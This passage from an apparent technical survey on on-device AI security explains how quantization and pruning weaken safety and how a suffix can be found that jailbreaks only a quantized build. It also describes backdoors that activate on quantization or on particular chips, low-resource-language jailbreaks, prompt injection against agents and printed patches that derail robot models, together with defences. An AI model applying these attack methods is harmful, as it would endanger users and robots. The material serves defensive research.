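*The Vulnerability Window* includes language models that judge by comparing two replies, a task similar to a guard model's. Quantizing a judge based on Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits flipped 37.6% of its decisions, while the formula predicted 23.6%. Many of the extra flips were in decisions with margins of three to five times *σ*, where the formula predicts almost none. Quantizing such a judge from 16 bits to 4 can therefore change even a clear verdict.

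A separate filter such as LiteLMGuard at least stays the same when the maker quantizes the main model. A detector that reads the main model's activations depends on values that quantization changes, so the maker would have to recalibrate it for each build.

### Pruning and distillation

Makers also shrink models by pruning, which sets some weights, usually the smallest, to zero. This can damage safety if refusals depend on many small weights. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* reports that guardrails failed rapidly in some very small models. But Gemma-2-2B lost at most 2% of its safety with 20% of its weights pruned, so the damage depends on the model here too. Al Hakim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Hong and colleagues that found quantization generally safer than pruning.

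In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. If the training examples contain few harmful requests, the small model has little chance to learn when to refuse. *LLM Inference Unveiled*, a 2024 survey, warns that such methods can substantially weaken safety and recommends further fine-tuning afterwards. The warning is brief and isn't based on measurements of current phone models. Developers can also use distillation to teach a model to refuse, as Alfarra and colleagues did when they trained soft prompts to imitate a model with a guard.

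### Attacks on the gap between two builds

The gap between a 16-bit model and its quantized copy gives attackers another opportunity. If a maker tests only the 16-bit version, an attacker can look for an input that this version refuses but the quantized copy obeys. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a single text *u* that would have this effect when added to many different harmful requests *r*. In simplified form, their objective was:

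$$\max_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,p_4(\text{comply} \mid r, u) + \lambda\, p_{16}(\text{refuse} \mid r, u)\,\big]$$

Here *p*₄ and *p*₁₆ are the probabilities from the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3-4B, and *λ* sets how much refusal by the 16-bit version counts in the search. The software that runs the 4-bit model doesn't provide gradients, so the researchers loaded the rounded weights into an ordinary 16-bit model and computed the gradients there. An attacker who extracts a quantized model from a phone could presumably do the same.

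The search took three hours on four data-centre processors and used 24 requests. The table shows the share of 426 other requests that each version complied with, as judged by a language model trained for that task.

| Version | Without the added text | With the added text |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35.92% | 32.63% |
| 4-bit | 44.13% | 46.24% |
| Gap | 8.2 points | 13.6 points |

The attack widened the gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the model, but mostly because the 16-bit version refused more often. The 4-bit version complied with only about nine more requests than before. The gap was 35.5 points when measured with a cruder judge that only looked for typical refusal phrases. The added text had often made the 4-bit version begin its reply as if it were complying, without giving much harmful content. Agnihotri and colleagues tested the attack on one model and report no confidence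 intervals.

Someone who wants to jailbreak the model on their own phone has no reason to make the 16-bit version refuse, because they can attack the phone's version directly with any of the methods described earlier. Making the 16-bit version refuse would help an attacker whose inputs must first pass a check on that version, for instance if a company screens prompts on its servers before sending them to phones.

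An attacker who controls the weights can create a much larger gap. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) shows how an attacker could publish a model that behaves well until a user quantizes it. The attack relies on many different weights rounding to the same value. In the earlier example, every weight between 0.125 and 0.175 becomes 0.15. The attacker starts with a model that misbehaves and trains it to behave well at full precision, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. Quantizing the published model therefore restores the bad behaviour, which tests at full precision would not show.

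Egashira and colleagues have since extended the attack to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. Dong and colleagues created a related attack, Q-Misalign, that also leaves the full-precision model looking harmless. These attacks all require the victim to use weights the attacker has prepared. A phone maker that trains its own model is therefore exposed only if someone tampers with the weights before release. An app developer who downloads a model from a public site is more exposed, but can test the quantized build before using it.

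Quantization can also hinder an attacker. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) studied a system that stores one original model and, for each customer, only the changes made by fine-tuning. Quantizing those changes made the models more resistant to fine-tuning that removes safeguards or plants hidden behaviour. Presumably the compression discarded part of what the models had learned from the harmful fine-tuning. It could also discard useful learning, and the researchers warn of lower performance and more invented facts.

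### Why chips give different answers

Two devices that store identical weights can still produce different outputs, because they may add numbers in different orders. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

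Real chips keep more digits, but a model adds up an enormous number of products, and different chips divide these sums among their parallel units differently. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 numbers whose exact sum is 1. An Nvidia A100 processor calculated 0.99999994, and a newer H100 calculated 0.99999905.

Such differences rarely matter unless a decision is almost tied. Kaya ran the 16-bit versions of two models in both llama.cpp and Apple's MLX software and found no significant difference in how often they gave harmful replies, though individual replies may still differ. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites a study that counts the decisions that flip when someone changes the software, restarts it or groups the requests differently. The study attributes only the flips beyond that number to quantization.

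Larger differences can come from software faults. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built 100,000 test models by combining fragments of about 4,000 real ones and tested them with random inputs on five processors. About 88,000 ran on all five. The researchers compared the outputs with those from an Nvidia H200, allowing for small numerical differences.

| Processor | Models whose output differed from Nvidia's |
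|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 0.2% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 0.4% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5.1% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 14.1% |

The order of addition was only one cause. Wen and colleagues found 11 faulty operations on the Mac and 13 on the Huawei processor. On the Mac, for example, an operation that adds elements to the edges of a list could overwrite existing data if it added too many. The platforms also handled invalid calculations differently. When a program divided a positive whole number by zero, Nvidia's processor returned the largest 32-bit number and the Mac returned zero. A defence that checks for such errors on one platform might therefore miss them on another.

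These percentages don't measure how often a real model would change its answer. The test models were artificial combinations with random inputs, which makes extreme values more likely, and none of the processors was a phone chip. The M4 Pro is the closest to a constrained device, and its result shows that a maker can't assume the same code behaves identically on a laptop and a server. The Mac and Huawei processors also lacked fast versions of some operations that quantized models and language models use. Some of these operations moved to the main processor without warning, which could make a defence much slower than it was in testing.

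### Backdoors that depend on the chip

Möller and colleagues show that an attacker can use tiny differences between chips to create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions. Their attack makes an image classifier label a particular picture correctly on one processor and wrongly on another. The attacker has to alter the weights before the victim installs the model, for instance by publishing the model or tampering with it in transit. The attacker must also know which processors the victim uses.

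The attack moves the decision boundary very close to the chosen picture, then makes further small changes to the model until it classifies the picture differently on the two processors. On a vision transformer, moving the boundary was enough by itself in 56% of attempts, and the full attack succeeded in 96%. In tests with several types of classifier and five Nvidia configurations, the success rate was at least 94% for almost every pair of configurations. The exception was two configurations of the same A100 chip, which gave identical results for one of the classifiers. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

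A backdoor of this kind affects only the pictures the attacker chose in advance. When the researchers targeted several pictures in one model, the success rate fell with each added picture, and the attack became ineffective beyond four. They also tested only image classifiers on Nvidia graphics processors, so it isn't known whether the attack would work on a phone's language model or a robot's controller.

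Running the altered models at mixed precision reduced the attack's success rate to between 10 and 25%, and changing the batch size helped only in some cases. A single step of fine-tuning on clean data worked much better, leaving the backdoor in about 6% of vision transformers and fewer than 1% of the other two types of classifier. A device maker that quantizes a downloaded model to 4 bits would probably remove most of these backdoors too, because the rounding changes the weights far more than the attack does. This would not help if the attacker supplied the model already quantized.

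## Does a defence carry over to another task or setting?

Quantizing a model or moving it to another chip doesn't change its task, but companies also reuse defences for new tasks because building and testing a defence is expensive. A company with a working filter for its chat assistant may use the same filter for an email agent, and later for a home robot.

### What developers fit a defence to

Developers fit a filter to a set of attacks *A*, a distribution *P* of typical harmless inputs, and the function *f* that the main model computes. They also choose a threshold *τ* at which the filter blocks an input. Roughly, they look for a filter *F* that meets two conditions:

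$$\max_{a \in A} S(F, \tau, f, a) \le s \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[F(x) \ge \tau\big] \le 0.01$$

*S* is the attack success rate and *s* is the highest rate the developers will accept. The second condition limits the false-positive rate to 1%. Tests before release can show only that both conditions hold for the original *A*, *P* and *f*. If any of these changes, the filter may miss attacks or flag too many harmless inputs. A new threshold can fix this only if the filter still gives hostile inputs higher scores than harmless ones.

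Other defences depend on the same things to different degrees. Adversarial training has no threshold but depends heavily on *A*. An anomaly detector may need no attacks, but it depends closely on *P*, and also on *f* if it reads the model's activations.

The table shows the same text filter in three products. The last row assumes a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors.

| | Chat assistant | Email agent | Home robot |
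|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The user asks for forbidden information | A stranger hides an instruction in an email | Someone puts a printed pattern in the camera's view |
| Harmless inputs | Questions | Emails, many of which contain instructions | Camera images and short commands |
| Main model | Language model | The same language model | Vision-language-action model |
| Inputs per task | 1 | 20 | 300 |
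| Tasks with a false alarm | 1% | 18% | 95% |

The chat assistant and the email agent use the same model but receive different attacks and harmless inputs. A filter trained to recognise dangerous subjects is unlikely to flag a polite request to forward an invoice. The chat assistant's threshold is also too low for the agent, because the agent reads 20 emails for each task and a false alarm on any of them interrupts the task.

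With the robot, all four change. The filter can still check the owner's commands, but it may have learned from chat messages to flag the word "knife", which would cause false alarms in a kitchen. It can't process camera images. Even an image filter with the same 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt most tasks, though probably fewer than 95%, because consecutive images look alike and false alarms would cluster.

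### Why failed transfer hurts defenders more

Attacks often fail to transfer too, but this costs the attacker less. An attacker can discard an input that doesn't work and try another, or look for a different victim. The maker needs the defence to hold wherever it ships. If *K* is the set of settings and *A*ₖ the attacks possible in setting *k*, the maker's exposure is:

$$\max_{k \in K} \; \max_{a \in A_k} \; S(d, a, k)$$

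Adding a setting can only raise this maximum or leave it unchanged. Suppose a company ships an assistant in 20 combinations of language, app and model version, and its defence has a 95% chance of holding up in each. If those chances are independent, the chance that it holds up in all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The asymmetry is weaker for an attacker who wants to harm one person. That attacker can't choose the setting, so an attack that fails on the victim's device is useless even if it works elsewhere.

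### Fine-tuning, languages and tools

Fine-tuning a model for a new job changes *f*. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety behaviour. Other studies they cite found the same effect from random noise in the weights. They suggest that safety training can leave a model safe at its exact weights *θ* but not at nearby ones, and measure this with:

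$$\text{Rob}_\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[L(\theta + \rho v)\big] - L(\theta)$$

Here *L* is a loss that grows as the model behaves less safely, *v* is a random direction and *ρ* sets the size of the change. A large value means small random changes to the weights make the model much less safe. After ordinary safety training, Liu and colleagues add a few steps that measure the loss at randomly altered weights and adjust the model to reduce it there. They report that this makes safety more robust with a modest amount of extra training, and it adds no computation on the phone.

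However, fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Kaya's experiments showed that real rounding errors can affect refusals quite differently from random errors of the same size, and the same may be true of fine-tuning. An app developer who fine-tunes a protected model would therefore have to test it again. The attacker may have less work, since many jailbreaks developed on a released model still succeed against fine-tuned versions of it.

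Safety training can also fail in a language that it barely covered. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into several languages with little training text. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation. GPT-4 is an old model, and the study tested the model's own refusals rather than a separate filter. But a small guard trained mostly on English probably has a similar weakness, and less capacity for learning many languages.

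A defence can also reduce accuracy more when the subject matter changes. The adversarial training that protected object detectors from latency attacks lowered accuracy far more on driving images than on a general image collection.

For agents with tools, even changing the underlying model can affect how well a defence works. Spotlighting gave some protection against adaptive prompt injections on GPT-5 Mini, but it failed almost every time on the other three models that Nasr and colleagues tested. Tools also let an attacker spread the harm over several steps. Opening a bank statement and sending an email are both ordinary, so a filter that checks each action separately may let an agent email the statement to a stranger.

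### How a printed patch misleads a robot

OpenVLA, an openly released vision-language-action model with about seven billion weights, is the usual target in research on attacking robots. Its vision encoder divides the camera image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a visual token. A language model processes these tokens together with the instruction, and its output determines how the arm and gripper move. The camera then takes another picture and the process repeats. A wrong movement changes what the next picture shows, so errors can build up.

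The language model uses attention weights to set how much each visual token affects the processing of each word. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) examined these weights in OpenVLA in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Normally, most of the weight for the instruction's words was on the robot arm and the relevant objects. A patch of random noise in the corner hardly changed this. A patch made with their attack, EDPA, drew most of the weight to itself and away from the objects.

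EDPA needs access only to the encoders. It adjusts the patch's pixels to make the visual tokens differ as much as possible from those of the clean image, and to change how closely they match the instruction's words. The resulting patches tend to look like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder has overfitted to arms because one appears in nearly every training picture.

Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, found a similar effect with other patches, whose visual tokens resembled those for a robot, as if there were a second arm in the picture. The VLA-Hijack attack instead suppressed the real arm's features. Almost every task depends on locating the arm, so a patch that interferes with this can work on tasks the attacker has never seen.

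### How far patches transfer in simulation

Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the layout, objects and goals respectively, while the Long suite has tasks with more steps. Xu and colleagues tested EDPA on OpenVLA, on a successor called OpenVLA-OFT, and on *π*₀, a model from a different family. The patches covered about 5% of the image. The table shows the share of tasks that failed, averaged over the four suites.

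| Model attacked | No patch | Random noise patch | Patch made on the same model | Patch made on its base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| *π*₀ | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 23.9% |

A patch made on the base model (the version before fine-tuning for LIBERO) was much less effective than one made on the fine-tuned model, and on *π*₀ it did little better than random noise. Patches transferred much better between tasks. Those made with images from the Spatial suite caused OpenVLA to fail every task in the other three suites, and on *π*₀ they were almost as effective as patches made for those suites. An attacker therefore gains more from having the fine-tuned model than from knowing the task.

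OpenVLA-OFT and *π*₀ also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch. In a real room, one printed patch would have to work from both viewpoints, so these results may overstate the threat.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, used an OpenVLA model to design patches that would transfer to models they could not access. Like EDPA, their method pushes the visual tokens away from their normal values. It also trains the patch to attract the model's attention and to resemble common action and direction words instead of the actual instruction. During training, it makes small changes to each image that counteract the patch, so the patch has to rely on features that are hard to disrupt.

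The mathematical argument for transfer assumes that the target's visual features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's:

$$f_{\text{target}}(x) = f_{\text{surrogate}}(x)\,M + e(x)$$

*M* is a fixed matrix and *e*(*x*) is the part it can't explain. If a patch changes the surrogate's features by Δ*z*, the change Δ*g* in the target's features satisfies:

$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}(M)\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert - \varepsilon$$

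Here *σ*ₘᵢₙ(*M*) is the smallest factor by which *M* can scale a change, and *ε* limits how much the unexplained part can vary. If *σ*ₘᵢₙ = 0.5 and *ε* = 1, a change of size 10 in the surrogate's features produces a change of at least 4 in the target's. If *σ*ₘᵢₙ is close to zero, the formula gives no useful lower bound. Lu and colleagues report that a linear function explained about 65% of the variation in one target's features, which makes transfer plausible but doesn't establish the value of *σ*ₘᵢₙ or *ε*. A large change in features also may not make the robot fail.

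They made one set of patches with a model and images from simulation, and another with a model and images from real robots. They tested both in simulation, with 100 attempts per suite. This table shows the share of tasks that succeeded, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Model attacked | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
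| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| *π*₀ | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

Both versions of OpenVLA-OFT descend from OpenVLA, whereas *π*₀ has a different architecture and training data. These patches transferred weakly to *π*₀, but the model is still vulnerable to patches made for it. In tests by Wang, Xu and Li, a VLA-Hijack patch made for *π*₀ with images from one suite reduced the model's average success rate from 92% to about 21%.

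Even the weaker patches could be useful to an attacker who doesn't care which robot fails. Reducing *π*₀'s success rate from 92% to 86% would rarely be noticeable on one robot, but it would mean about 600 more failures a day across a fleet performing 10,000 tasks daily.

### Printed patches on real robots

A printed patch has to work under real lighting and through a real camera. Lu and colleagues tested theirs on a physical robot arm, running three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time. Nine trials are too few to estimate a success rate.

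The strongest physical evidence comes from *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which used an 18-centimetre square printed patch, mounted facing the overhead camera of an industrial robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. In 50 trials per condition, the patch reduced success from 72% to 12% when the robot had to put a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% when it had to move a toy tiger between bowls.

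In this attack, the attacker sees only the beginning of the task. The attack places a patch where the model's attention is highest, then adjusts the patch to shift attention away from the objects named in the instruction and make the arm's path more curved. In simulation, making a patch from the first 30 frames took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor. The attacker still needs access to the model's internal attention and other information, so the attack doesn't work on a complete black box.

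### JPEG compression and blur

Image compression and blurring need little enough computation to run on almost any robot. They can remove the tiny pixel changes of a classic adversarial example, but they may not stop patches.

Wang, Han and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 60 or a Gaussian blur with a radius of two pixels to every patched image in simulation. The average attack success rate was 79.2% with compression, 80.2% with blur and 81.0% with neither. These rates count every failed task, including those that OpenVLA would have failed without a patch. The attackers had not adapted the patches to either defence. The defences probably had little effect because compression and blur mostly remove fine detail, while these patches covered 42 by 42 pixels and could contain much larger shapes.

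### RECLAIM

RECLAIM, by Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), tries to find the patch and cover it, without retraining or a second model. It looks for image regions that persistently attract attention, then discounts those where the arm and gripper should be, since attention there is legitimate.

RECLAIM tries nine edits on up to five suspicious regions, such as greying out a region, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It runs the robot's model on the edited images and favours edits that reduce both attention to the region and uncertainty in the model's choice of action. Attention to the rest of the image must also be similar across different kinds of edit. If no edit passes these checks, RECLAIM leaves the image unchanged. It repeats the full search every 20 steps and stores edits that worked.

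On OpenVLA in LIBERO, RECLAIM raised the robot's success rate from 0% to 52.9% under the UADA attack and from 0% to 54.6% under the attack by Lu and colleagues. Under UPA, which pushes the arm in the wrong direction, RECLAIM raised it only from 8.8% to 38.3%. Without a patch, an undefended robot succeeded 68.8% of the time.

The results were much weaker on another model, NORA. Its success rate under UADA rose from 37.1% to 40.1%, which could easily be chance with about 240 attempts per condition. This gain hardly supports RECLAIM's ability to protect different models, though Zhu and colleagues present it as evidence that it can.

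RECLAIM also interfered with harmless inputs in the Long suite. Without a patch, success fell from 50% to 30%, though the difference was only four successes in 20 attempts. With a harmless grey square, success fell from 53.3% to 28.3% over 60 attempts. On longer tasks, RECLAIM has more chances to cover something the robot needs.

The average time per step on a powerful desktop graphics processor rose from 265 to 549 milliseconds. That average includes full searches that took about 5.9 seconds each. A robot might stop for that long every 20 steps, and for longer on a smaller processor.

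Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM against patches made in advance, not against an attacker who knew about the defence, and they report no physical test. An adaptive attacker could look for a patch that misleads the robot without attracting enough attention for RECLAIM to inspect it.

### Comparing the camera with the joints

Wang, Xu and Li's defence uses information that a patch can't change. It calculates where the robot's arm should appear in the image, using the joint positions from the robot's proprioceptive sensors, the robot's dimensions and the camera's position. It then checks whether the model's visual tokens place the arm there.

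For this check, the defence uses the Mahalanobis distance that other anomaly detectors use. It collects tokens from clean images and fits one distribution to those that show the robot and another to the background. Each new token gets a score for how much better it fits the robot distribution. The defence converts the scores into weights *w*ₖ that add up to 1 and calculates:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, r_k^2}$$

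Here *r*ₖ is the distance from token *k* to the nearest part of the region where the arm should be. If all the weight lies in that region, *D* is zero. If 10% of it lies on a patch eight squares away, *D* is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 squares. When *D* exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the tokens that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the encoder from using them.

The team measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.974 to 0.999 against eight attacks on OpenVLA, and from 0.950 to 0.998 against four attacks on *π*₀.

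Some older detectors worked on only one of the two models. ARMOR, which looks for unusual attention patterns, scored 0.853 on OpenVLA against the attack by Lu and colleagues. On *π*₀, against patches made for that model, it scored 0.439, which is worse than guessing.

The new defence also worked under unfamiliar lighting and backgrounds. Its AUROC stayed at or above 0.905 in every suite, although the two distributions were not refitted. However, AUROC measures how well the scores separate clean images from attacked ones, and doesn't show whether the old threshold still works. If new lighting raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same while false alarms increased.

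On a real arm, the team tested one task, putting a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

This team tested attackers who knew about the defence, but only in simulation with OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. One attack tried to preserve the robot's visual features, and another included *D* in its objective. Patches that avoided disturbing those features or raising *D* did little more harm than random noise.

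Both attacks were variants of UADA, so a patch that misleads the model about an object while leaving the arm's features alone might still work. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that their defence can't stop every attack of this kind, but argue that such patches would transfer less well between tasks. The physical attack by Wang, Han and colleagues already moves attention away from the objects named in the instruction. Nobody has reported testing the joint-sensor defence against it.

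### Encoders that keep their robustness

Some defences do carry over to new tasks. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues adversarially trained CLIP, a vision encoder that many larger models use. Their method makes the new encoder *E* give nearly the same output for an altered image as the original encoder *E*₀ gives for the clean one:

$$\min_{E} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \lVert E(x + \delta) - E_0(x) \rVert^2 \Big]$$

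OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images, both became more robust to small pixel changes with the new encoder. Neither needed retraining. The robustness carries over because the larger model receives only the encoder's output, so an attack that hardly changes that output usually hardly changes the answer, whatever the task.

The protection covers only the changes in Δ, which were small and spread over the whole image, so it may not cover a patch. A jailbreak written in text bypasses the vision encoder. A robot maker may also be unable to use the encoder, since OpenVLA uses two others, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A maker that fine-tunes a robust encoder for its own robot changes the function that the original team tested.

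Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to patches by fine-tuning OpenVLA's own encoder on images with EDPA patches. They used every intermediate patch from the search and regularly restarted the search from random noise, so that the encoder wouldn't learn to resist only one pattern. The average failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 65.8%. Failures also fell under two attacks that they had not used in training, from 97.4% to 61.4% under UPA and from 97.4% to 78.3% under UADA. The encoder stayed the same size, so the defence adds no computation on the robot.

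All three robot defences were tested against EDPA on OpenVLA in LIBERO. The table shows average success rates. The patches, their positions and the number of attempts differed, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Defence | No patch: undefended / defended | EDPA patch: undefended / defended | Tested against attackers who knew it | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder fine-tuning | 74.7% / 73.3% | 0% / 34.2% | None reported | None reported |
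| RECLAIM | 68.8% / 67.5% | 3.3% / 53.8% | None reported | None reported |
| Joint-sensor check | 68.0% / 68.0% | 0.3% / 62.0% | Two attacks on one suite | One task, 20 trials per condition |

Xu and colleagues don't describe the obvious adaptive test, which is to make new patches against the finished encoder. CertVLA, a certified defence for these models, offers a proof for patches within a stated limit, but it has to run the model several times for each decision.

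Wang, Xu and Li call their defence model-agnostic, and the same method did work on both OpenVLA and *π*₀. But to use it on a new robot, a maker would need that robot's dimensions and camera position, and would have to fit the two distributions to its encoder and choose a threshold. Knocking the camera out of position could also put the expected arm in the wrong place and cause false alarms until someone recalibrated the camera.

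## Which protections withstand adaptation, and what do they cost on a device?

The evidence for the joint-sensor check is that attacks on it failed, so a better attack might still defeat it. Two kinds of protection depend less on predicting the attack: certified defences, which rely on a mathematical proof, and protection by design, which limits the harm a model can do if an attack succeeds. Each uses computing power or reduces usefulness, and often does both.

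### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the best-known certified defence, the device adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs an image classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. An attacker's small change to the image shifts each noisy copy only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* exactly how much protection this gives.

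Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The vote's winner stays the same for any attack smaller than:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is about 0.64. An attacker can then change one pixel value by up to 163 of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about five levels each, without changing the winner.

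The proof holds for any classifier and any attack smaller than *R*, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. But the noise makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly and guaranteed a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. A version with more noise guaranteed a correct label within a radius of 2 for 19% of images, but labelled only 57% of unaltered images correctly.

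### Predicting and certifying

Predicting a label requires classifying 100 noisy copies of the input, and certifying a useful radius around that input requires 100,000. If a phone takes 20 milliseconds per copy, prediction takes 2 seconds and certification takes about 33 minutes.

In the ImageNet tests, predicting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. If the vote is too close, the method gives no answer, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause this by bringing the vote close to a tie. A robot that relies on smoothing therefore needs something safe to do when it gets no answer.

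Certifying takes longer because the tester has to estimate *p*_A from a sample and allow for sampling error. If 100 copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that *p*_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5*σ*. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to about 3.8*σ*. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

A maker could certify a set of test pictures in its data centre and ship a device that only predicts. The maker would know how often the guarantee held for the test pictures, but the device would not check whether it held for each new picture from its camera.

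Even prediction is slow for a robot that has 33 milliseconds per picture. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version of smoothing that uses only integer arithmetic. On general-purpose processors and mobile devices, it ran four to five times as fast as certified methods that use floating-point arithmetic, with comparable accuracy. A similar speed-up would reduce the 2 seconds to 0.4 seconds at best.

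### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only image changes within a radius of 0.64, and some attacks are larger. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change every pixel value by up to eight levels, which can reach a size of 1.74 on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values). A patch of 42 by 42 pixels that changes each value by 50 levels has a size of about 14. The proof also does not apply to jailbreaks written in text.

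The proof also applies only to the build that the tester used, because quantization can change *p*_A and *p*_B. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) certifies a quantized or pruned version of a model with less computation than starting again. The tester estimates how often the original and the new version disagree on noisy copies of a picture. If they disagree at most 2% of the time, then at worst *p*_A falls from 0.9 to 0.88 and *p*_B rises from 0.1 to 0.12, which reduces the guaranteed radius from 0.64 to 0.59. The maker would still have to do this for each build.

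### Covering every possible patch

Certified patch defences cover parts of the image instead of adding noise. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can arrange a set of masks so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a chosen size. If the masks are *M* pixels wide and *s* pixels apart, they can cover any patch up to *P* pixels wide, as long as:

$$P \le M - s + 1$$

For example, masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart can cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

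The defender also doesn't know which mask covers the patch, so PatchCleanser, an earlier defence for image classifiers, applies masks in pairs. It chooses a first mask and then tries every second mask with it. One of the second masks must hide the patch, so if the label is the same for all of them, it is the label the classifier gives with the patch hidden.

A robot's movements are continuous numbers, so they rarely match exactly. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, therefore allow small differences. Let *A*ᵢ be the movement that the model proposes with mask *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ the movement with masks *i* and *j* together. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, CertVLA accepts *A*ᵢ if:

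$$\max_j \frac{d(A_{ij}, A_i)}{Q_{ij}} \le \tau$$

Here *d* measures the difference between two movements, and *Q*ᵢⱼ is close to the largest difference that this pair of masks normally causes on clean images. The threshold *τ* comes from further runs without attacks.

Lu and colleagues prove that an accepted movement is within this tolerance of one the model would make with the patch hidden. The proof holds for any pattern on the patch, even if the patch moves between pictures, but it assumes that the altered area fits inside a square of the chosen size in each camera's image. An attacker could violate this assumption by printing a larger patch or putting it closer to the camera.

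The proof alone doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task. That guarantee also requires assuming that the robot will succeed whenever all its movements stay within the tolerance, which a maker would find very hard to check for every possible run.

The table gives average results on the four LIBERO suites. "Succeeded" means the defended robot completed the task under attack, and "certified" means it also passed the check at every decision. The texture attacks alter an object's surface instead of adding a patch.

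| Model | Patch: succeeded / certified | Texture: succeeded / certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% / 82.5% | 70.3% / 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% / 94.0% | 78.0% / 76.8% |
| *π*₀ | 83.5% / 61.8% | 84.0% / 62.5% |
| *π*₀.₅ | 90.8% / 76.5% | 94.5% / 88.5% |

The results are strong, but a new patch could still lower the success rate below the certified percentages. It can't push an accepted movement outside the tolerance, but it could make the check fail more often. When the check fails, CertVLA uses the best movement it has found, without a certificate. A maker could have the robot stop instead, but that would let an attacker halt it.

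The check can also fail without an attack, and the setting used in these tests guarantees only that at least half of clean runs pass every check. On a physical robot arm running *π*₀.₅, nine of ten trials succeeded without a patch, four with a patch, and six with both the patch and CertVLA. Only three of those six were certified. With so few trials, the improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance.

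The main results don't include running times, but the number of model runs can be calculated from the algorithm. With *K* masks, each decision takes at least *K* + 2 runs and at most *K*² + *K* + 1. One of the tested layouts has 64 masks, so a decision takes between 66 and 4,161 runs. At 20 milliseconds per run, that is between 1.3 and 83 seconds. Each decision can cover several movements, and a fast processor could handle several masked images at once, but the defence would probably still be too slow on a small robot.

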